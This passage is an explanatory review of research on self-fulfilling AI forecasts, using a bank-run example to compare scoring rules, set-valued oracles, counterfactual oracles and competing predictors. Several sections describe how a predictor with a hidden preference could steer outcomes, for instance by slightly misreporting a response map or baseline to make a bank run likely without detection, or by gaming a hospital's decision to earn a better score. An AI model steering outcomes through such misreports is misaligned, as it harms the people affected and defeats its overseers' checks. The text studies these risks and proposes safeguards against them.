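As of 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that offers a language model several forecasts that would each come true if announced and records which one it announces. The nearest evidence comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which tested a different behavior, whether learners would use their influence over future data to make their own task easier.

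In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. Under squared error, the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Doing so added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error later.

Learners almost never found the trick under ordinary gradient training. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations, learners often began to use the trick, even though the measure of accuracy had not changed.

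Their second test was a game in which an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the agents should not have cooperated. The basic learners did not cooperate without an outer loop, but adding one often led agents to cooperate, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

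The outer loop wasn't always necessary. The researchers also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and in 10 of 30 runs the agents settled on cooperating most of the time. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they often received the reward for cooperating earlier just as they cooperated again, and they wrongly credited it to the later move. Without a special setup that gave them a made-up memory of one earlier round and a fixed starting state, the agents always learned not to cooperate.

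Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Learners trained this way changed users more than ordinary learners of the same accuracy only when that accuracy was above 60%. Because the researchers built the simulation to make recommendations change users, it shows only that an outer loop can increase the effect.

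As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's trick went to its successor. In the first two tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent replacements still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't help in the news simulation.

These experiments support the explanation based on scores. Learners gave up accuracy now for more accuracy later, and the outer loop kept them because they were more accurate overall. A newspaper that tried several AI systems for a year and kept the most accurate would have a similar outer loop. With banks whose fixed points are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the systems that happened to announce 0.9 would have the better records, even if none of them compared scores. With the original bank, 0.1 and 0.9 tie, so this selection would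 neither favour nor remove a preference for runs.

### Would training produce a preference?

Rubi and Johannes point out that several policies can do equally well on historical records but behave differently once forecasts affect outcomes. In their example, the chance of A becomes 80% if the predictor announces 80%, and 30% if it announces 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score picks 80%, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.58 for 30%. A predictor that aims only for accuracy needs another way to choose.

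They think training is more likely to produce the accuracy-only kind because it is simpler. A score maximiser has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report, and the second step gains it nothing in training. The same reasoning makes an elaborate goal less likely, since a predictor can break ties without one by announcing the first fixed point it finds. But this is only an argument from simplicity, and a preference that already serves another purpose in the system might add very little complexity.

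A concern for future accuracy could also break the tie. Suppose 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score this week, but a bank that collapses will need no more forecasts. A predictor that minimises its total error over its lifetime would favour the run, because it would face fewer questions, while one that maximises its total score would favour calm, because each accurate forecast adds 0.82. Rubi and Johannes consider such a tiebreaker dangerous but don't see how training would select a predictor that ignores future effects except in a tie. They expect a trained predictor to announce the first fixed point it finds or, if it has found several, the one with the highest expected accuracy.

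They also conjecture that self-consistent forecasts will usually look good to the people who hear them, because people avoid actions that they expect to turn out badly for them. They allow for exceptions in which it is in each person's own interest to act on a forecast of a bad outcome, such as selling shares when the market is forecast to fall. A bank run is another exception, so the conjecture does little to rule out self-consistent forecasts of bank runs.

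### Training without a signal from consequences

Bengio and colleagues argue that a suitable training process would make hidden preferences unlikely. Their proposed system, the Predictor, is trained on a fixed set of records to match the probabilities a Bayesian would assign after seeing them. The training may not reward or select any version for the effects of its published answers. This rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, as the newspaper did when it kept the AI with the best record.

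They prove that the probability of such training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, not that it is zero. They group untrained Predictors by training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because nothing in training specifically favours the dangerous Predictors, although training could favour some feature that happens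 to be more common among them.

The bank is a difficult case for this argument because announcing 0.9 instead of 0.1 isn't an error. If the Predictor chose between them, it could make a run likely without ever forecasting inaccurately. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by having the Predictor estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement, which amounts to reporting the response map. A separate program then decides what to publish, using explicit rules that people can inspect.

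A Predictor with a preference could then influence the choice only by misreporting the response map, which would lower its score, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the program publishes whichever forecast appears closest to self-consistent. If the Predictor reports that announcing 0.1 would lead to a chance of 0.101, the program rejects 0.1 in favour of 0.9, and the misreport lowers the Predictor's expected quadratic score by only 0.000002. Doing this deliberately for many banks would take the kind of coordination that Bengio and colleagues consider rare. However, a slight tendency to overstate small chances would shift the program's choice in the same direction for every bank, even if the Predictor had no preference.

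They also define neutrality formally. If we relabel future events in a way that leaves the prior unchanged, a neutral Predictor's answers must stay the same. In their example, a marker moves left or right at each step, and the chance of a move to the right equals the Predictor's forecast of that chance whenever the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A neutral Predictor can't steer the marker towards a chosen point on the right, because it would have to treat the mirror-image point on the left the same way. It could still steer towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

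For most banks, a run and a quiet week aren't interchangeable, because past records contain far more quiet weeks. Swapping them would change the prior, so a Predictor could consistently favour one of them without violating this definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition guarantees neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even.

Their argument is theoretical, and they say nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but couldn't prove it. Today's language models don't meet the argument's conditions. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, which Bengio and colleagues think may pass on human drives, and then reward them for answers that human evaluators like. So if the newspaper asked an ordinary language model to forecast the run, it couldn't use this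 argument to rule out a hidden preference.

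## Can the people who ask the question fix the selection rule?

The people who ask the question can fix the selection rule in advance, so that the predictor doesn't choose between 0.1 and 0.9. To do this, they have to supply something the response map doesn't contain, such as a judgement about whose losses matter or an estimate of what depositors would do without a forecast. They can also change the question so that it has a single correct answer, though that answer may be less useful to depositors.

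### Designing the score

The newspaper's owners could add a bonus to the predictor's score for the outcome they want. Under the quadratic rule, a bonus of about 0.06 for no run moves a score maximiser's announced chance of a run from 100% to about 3%. The bonus makes a run unlikely, but the forecast is still wrong because the true chance is about 8%. An accuracy-only predictor would ignore the bonus.

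Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a predictor that maximises its expected score never brings about a chance strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. If it announces p and the resulting chance f(p) is in that range, its expected score S(p, f(p)) is at most G(f(p)), the expected score for forecasting f(p) if the chance stayed at f(p). Because G is strictly convex, G(f(p)) is less than the larger of G(0.1) and G(0.9). Forecasting 0.1 or 0.9 is accurate, so at least one of them scores better than p. The owners can therefore use their choice of rule to select 0.1 or 0.9, but not a chance in between, such as 0.6.

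They can't get an exactly honest forecast from a score maximiser either, at least with a smooth scoring rule. The predictor would stay at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 only if it had no stake there in whether a run happened. That stake is the slope of G, which is zero only at G's lowest point. A rule that removed the incentive to exaggerate at 0.1 would therefore make 0.1 the lowest-scoring of the three honest forecasts.

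The owners can still get nearly honest forecasts. A score maximiser's error is f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), so the owners need a rule whose curvature g′ is large compared with its stake g. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that exponential rules achieve this for yes-or-no events. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the stake divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. For the bank, that slope is about 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error below one percentage point. The mirror-image rule, G(p) = e^(K(1 − p)), works equally well and favours the low end. With K = 125, it leads a score maximiser to announce about 9.5% when the true chance is about 9.8%.

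The drawback is that a small misreport matters about 10⁴³ times as much at 0.1 as at 0.9, so a predictor trained on such a rule would have almost no incentive to learn about banks that are likely to fail.

Theorem 6 shows that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem. The owners don't know the response map, so they need a rule that works for every map up to a given steepness L. To keep the error below ε for all of them, the curvature has to be roughly L/ε times the stake. Curvature is the rate at which the stake grows, so the stake has to grow exponentially. For L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the penalty for overstating by two percentage points must vary at least sevenfold across true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For an allowed error of 0.001 and an overstatement of 0.2 percentage points, the ratio of the largest penalty to the smallest is at least about 5 × 10²⁰.

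With three or more outcomes, even extreme scoring rules have a limit. The honest score is then a bowl-shaped surface, and a forecaster can move sideways along a curve of constant height, which is impossible in a yes-or-no forecast. By itself, a small sideways misreport lowers her score very little. In the proof of Theorem 7, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response map in which such a misreport moves the true probabilities to where the honest score is higher, so she gains overall.

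The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that the error is large. When influence is weak, the error in the theorem's construction is about 0.013 times the steepness, whereas the upper bound for the quadratic rule with three outcomes is about 0.82 times the steepness. A much better practical rule may therefore exist.

### Choosing the best forecast for the audience

People could ask for every self-consistent forecast and choose one themselves, instead of influencing the choice through the score. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a predictor should ideally either not think about influencing the world or choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also suggest using a predictor only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable, which would rule out the bank example.

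If every depositor prefers calm, they would choose 0.1, which payoff dominance also selects when applied to their payoffs. The middle forecast, 0.6, is rarely the best by this standard either. If people care only about whether a run happens, their average payoff is linear in its probability, so either 0.1 or 0.9 is best unless they are indifferent. For 0.6 to be best, the forecast itself would have to affect their payoffs, for example by prompting an inspection.

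People's interests may conflict. Suppose a run costs each of 90 depositors 1 and earns each of ten traders, who have bet on the bank's collapse, 15. Announcing 0.9 instead of 0.1 makes a run more likely by 0.8, which on average costs the depositors 72 in total and earns the traders 120. The combined payoff is higher with 0.9, but most people would vote for 0.1. Payoff dominance selects neither, so someone has to decide whether a trader's gain can make up for a depositor's loss.

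The people who ask for a forecast may also not be the people it affects. King and Mertens discuss computer systems that police use to predict where crime is likely. Extra patrols go to the predicted area and record more crime there, so the prediction comes true even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. The patrols affect the area's residents, although the forecast was made for the police. Similarly, a lender might find that forecasts of a 5% and a 30% chance of default would each come true, because the higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the lender earned more at the higher rate, choosing the forecast that was best for the lender would harm the borrower.

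King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the results, since the predictor can point out that the forecast was true. If a newspaper announces 0.9 and a run follows, that defence is misleading, because announcing 0.1 would have been just as accurate. Disclosing the alternatives would expose this, but the newspaper can't just print all three numbers beside its chosen forecast. Depositors would react to the whole list, and a number that comes true when printed alone may not come true as part of a list.

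### Answering with a set

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a way to account for this reaction when publishing several numbers. Heitzig worries that an AI with several true answers available could learn to choose among them for its own purposes, and therefore wants a rule that determines the whole answer. Heitzig doesn't object to forecasts that influence people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

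The answer is a set C of probabilities, and f(C) is the true chance of a run after the newspaper publishes C. If C contains one number, the response map we already have gives f(C). If C is empty, the newspaper has declined to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

Requiring only that the true chance f(C) belong to C is too weak, because the whole range from 0 to 1 always passes. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also pass and have no number in common, so there is no smallest passing set and someone would again have to choose. The requirement also doesn't account for readers narrowing the answer down. A depositor who reads "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and act on that.

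Heitzig's stronger condition, called strong self-consistency, is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Readers may narrow the published set C to any subset C′ and act as if the newspaper had published C′. The resulting chance must still be in C, and every number in C must result from some such narrowing. Readers can always narrow C to the empty set, which gives the baseline, so every set that meets the condition contains the baseline.

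Several sets may be strongly self-consistent, and Heitzig selects the smallest, which we can build in rounds from the empty set. Suppose the baseline is 0.5. The empty set's only subset is itself, so the first round gives {0.5}. This set has two subsets, the empty set and {0.5}, so the second round adds f(0.5) = 0.476. The third round adds f(0.476) = 0.446 and the reaction to the pair of 0.476 and 0.5. Each round keeps the earlier numbers, because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists. The rounds may approach some of its members without reaching them, so Heitzig also includes such limits.

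The result can be a set of scattered points, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. A simple theorem for these has two main conditions: a higher single forecast must never lower the true chance, and an interval must never produce a chance outside the range that the single forecasts within it would produce. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that retraining would reach from the baseline.

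With a baseline of 0.5, the bank's interval is [0.1, 0.5]. The second condition holds if, for example, depositors act on the midpoint of any interval they read. They would treat [0.1, 0.5] as a forecast of 0.3, and the true chance of a run would be 0.246, which is inside the interval. The first condition fails very slightly for forecasts below 0.007, but that doesn't affect this interval.

Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and the baseline is 0.4. A wide range of answers unsettles her and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set then contains every forecast from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below 0.8 and never crosses it.

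Heitzig offers an "even-handed" version for people who think the answer should mention every forecast that could come true. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the self-consistent forecasts. In the startup example, this set is [0.10, 0.90]. If the founder reads it, her chance of success is about 0.41.

### Has the choice gone?

The people who set the rule now choose instead of the predictor. They have to decide whether to report intervals or arbitrary sets, and whether to report the smallest answer or the even-handed one. Heitzig calls the second choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which answer is better. The proposal is meant to move these decisions to people, who can make them once, before they know which bank they will ask about.

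The baseline is a bigger problem. If it is 0.59, the bank's interval is [0.1, 0.59]. If it is 0.61, the interval is [0.61, 0.9]. When depositors act on the midpoint, the true chance of a run is about 29% in the first case and 78% in the second. An error of two percentage points in estimating the baseline can therefore determine whether the bank suffers a run.

Heitzig shows that we can't fix the jump at 0.6 by running the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. With a baseline of 0.55, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.9, so the interval would be [0.55, 0.9]. A depositor who narrowed it to 0.55 would help produce a true chance of 0.538, which is outside the interval. The jump would also move to 0.5, halfway between 0.1 and 0.9, where nothing about the depositors' behaviour changes.

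The baseline is also hard to check. A newspaper that publishes every week never sees what happens when it publishes nothing. Heitzig lists a more general form of this problem as open, since an outcome tests only the report that the newspaper made. A predictor that aimed to cause a run could report a baseline of 0.59 as 0.61, and no outcome would reveal it. The newspaper could guard against this by withholding its forecast in randomly chosen weeks.

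Depositors also have to decide how to act on an interval. If they narrow [0.1, 0.5] to 0.4, the true chance is 0.355, so the published interval still contains the true chance, but the number they acted on is wrong. Their number would come true only if they narrowed the interval to 0.1. The even-handed interval for the bank, [0.1, 0.9], gives them almost no help in deciding whether to withdraw.

### Asking what would happen without a forecast

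If the answer depends so much on the baseline, the newspaper could ask for the baseline instead. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a version of this in 2017, called a counterfactual oracle. The predictor estimates what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it is scored only when a random draw has kept the answer hidden. The answer can't affect the outcomes used for scoring, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty and no selection rule is needed.

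Heitzig objects that the question is about a world where nobody has read the answer, and a depositor who reads it is no longer in that world. How much this matters depends on the response map. In the bank example, publishing any baseline from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the true chance by at most 5.4 percentage points, so the baseline is a fairly good forecast. In the game with two depositors, where each withdraws if the forecast is above 0.4, publishing a baseline of 0.5 makes a run certain.

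Asking a counterfactual question also rules out doing better than the baseline. If the baseline is 0.7, the newspaper publishes 0.7 and the true chance is 0.718, although publishing 0.1 would also have been accurate.

### Written tie-breaks

Bengio and colleagues let people fix the selection rule. Their Predictor only estimates what would happen after each possible announcement q, treating the announcement as an intervention, and each of these questions has a single answer. The Scaffold, a separate program that publishes the forecasts, therefore chooses among the self-consistent ones.

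They require "explicit, audited criteria" for every such decision, including the choice among several self-consistent forecasts. The criteria they accept include the training objective, calibration on past data, fixed tests and how closely a forecast satisfies q = f(q). None of these can decide between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The first three evaluate the Predictor, which is the same whichever number the Scaffold publishes, and all three forecasts satisfy q = f(q) exactly. They also allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If the harm is a bank run, this criterion selects 0.1.

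Their system has a second check that can affect the choice. Before publishing, it compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the forecast, and withholds any forecast that raises them by a set amount or more. If the probability of a run without a forecast (the baseline) is 0.5, announcing 0.6 raises the log-odds by 0.41 and announcing 0.9 raises them by 2.2, while announcing 0.1 lowers them, so a limit of 0.3 allows only the forecast of 0.1. If the baseline is 0.05, even announcing 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.75, so the newspaper publishes nothing. That is reasonable, since a run is then less likely with no forecast than with any of the accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues note that this check assumes silence is the cautious option, which won't always be true.

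The next table compares the results for two baselines. The true chance of a run after each announcement is in brackets, assuming depositors act on the midpoint of an interval.

| Baseline | Counterfactual answer | Smallest interval | Even-handed interval | Least harmful accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (0.476) | 0.1 to 0.5 (0.246) | 0.1 to 0.9 (0.476) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (0.718) | 0.7 to 0.9 (0.821) | 0.1 to 0.9 (0.476) | 0.1 (0.1) |

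When the baseline is 0.7, Heitzig's smallest interval makes a run more likely than silence would, while the harm criterion makes it much less likely. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as a criterion for the Scaffold to use. Its advantage is that nobody has to define harm, but for an ordinary bank that seems a poor reason to accept an 82% chance of a run. The advantage is greater when people disagree about what counts as harm or don't trust the system's estimates of it.

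Defining harm can be difficult even for a bank. Suppose a run destroys whatever money is still in the bank when it fails. After a forecast of 0.1, 90% of the deposits are still there, while after a forecast of 0.9, depositors have moved all but 5% elsewhere. The average loss is 9% of deposits after the first forecast and 4.5% after the second. The criterion therefore selects 0.1 if the harm is a failed bank and 0.9 if it is lost savings. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people and call it a "very difficult normative question". Writing the criterion down lets others see which definition the newspaper used, but it doesn't show that the definition was right.

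### Forecasts for each possible action

When a forecast affects the outcome only because one decision-maker acts on it, she can ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one group, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and any other leads to none. A predictor that maximises its score announces exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

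If the hospital instead asks for the risk with and without extra care, there is one correct pair of answers, 20% with it and 90% without. But a score maximiser scores higher by reporting the 90% correctly and claiming that the risk with extra care is even higher. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody tests the false claim, and the predictor earns a good score because the outcome is fairly predictable. The client who chose between two actions had the same problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor solves it if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

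Hudson's solution is to add a second predictor. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy score minus the other's, for the action the hospital takes. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. Suppose one predictor forecasts that 95% of patients will die with extra care, and the other forecasts 20%. The hospital uses the 20% forecast and provides the care, and 20% die. The first predictor's squared error is 0.75² = 0.5625 and the second's is zero, so the first scores −0.5625 and the second scores 0.5625. If both had forecast 95%, either could have gained 0.5625 by forecasting 20% instead.

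Neither predictor gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable action, because predictability raises both scores equally and the increases cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that the decision-maker takes her preferred action in every equilibrium. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all actions alike, and likewise all outcomes and all predictors, only this kind of zero-sum rule has these advantages. Developers are therefore unlikely to get them unless they deliberately make predictors compete.

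Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training, in which predictors could learn from their effect on the decision, made them more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about all eight actions together. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

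The theorems assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. The simulation relaxed this slightly by using two somewhat different predictions from the same model. The basic rule gives only a weak incentive for honesty about actions nobody takes. The actions also have to be specific enough that a forecast can't influence the details. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit might still let the forecast influence what she orders.

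### Competition when the whole public reacts

A bank run results from many people's decisions. A regulator could ask for the chance of a run with and without a deposit guarantee, but if she published the answers, the forecast for "no guarantee" could still be self-fulfilling. Hudson doesn't analyse this case, but we can apply the zero-sum rule to the original bank. Suppose two predictors each name a number, the newspaper publishes the average, and each predictor's score is its quadratic score minus the other's.

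If both predictors forecast 0.9, one of them can gain by switching to 0.2, because the published average falls to 0.55 and the true chance to 0.538, which is slightly closer to 0.2 than to 0.9. If both forecast 0.6, one can gain by switching to 0.7, because the average rises to 0.65 and the true chance to 0.66. If both forecast 0.1, neither can gain by switching. Competition with averaging therefore selects 0.1, although nobody asked for a low forecast.

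The result depends on how the newspaper combines the two numbers. If it publishes one of them by coin toss, then whatever the two forecasts are, at least one predictor can gain by switching. When both forecast 0.1, for example, one gains on average by switching to 0.75, because that forecast comes nearly true whenever the newspaper publishes it. Adding a competitor therefore doesn't remove the selection problem for a public forecast, because the publication method either determines which forecast is selected or leaves the competition without a stable result.

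### Conditioning on what the forecast changes

Boeken and colleagues use a more general kind of conditional forecast. They condition on observable facts chosen so that, given those facts, the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. For the bank, such a fact might be how much money depositors withdraw by noon. If the forecast can cause a run only by changing these withdrawals, the chance of a run at a given level of withdrawals doesn't depend on what the newspaper announces. Each level then has only one correct forecast, so there are no longer several self-consistent answers.

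Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to produce correct forecasts. Suppose a predictor publishes a table giving the chance of a bank run for each level of withdrawals by noon. The true chance is 0.5 if depositors withdraw little and 0.9 if they withdraw a lot, and an honest table would keep early withdrawals low. An honest predictor then has an expected quadratic score of 0.5. If the predictor instead overstates the danger after low withdrawals, and this frightens depositors into withdrawing a lot, its correct forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.82. The false forecast is never tested because withdrawals were high. Boeken and colleagues identify two solutions. One applies when a decision-maker acts on forecasts that separate in this way. The other rewards predictors according to the estimated distance between forecast and truth, which requires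 several similar banks.

Even an honest table wouldn't show depositors how many people will withdraw by noon, which each of them needs to know. In the game with two depositors, it would show that a run is certain if the other one withdraws and won't happen if both stay, which both depositors already knew. With the table, the newspaper no longer has to choose between self-consistent forecasts, but the depositors still have to guess which outcome the others expect.
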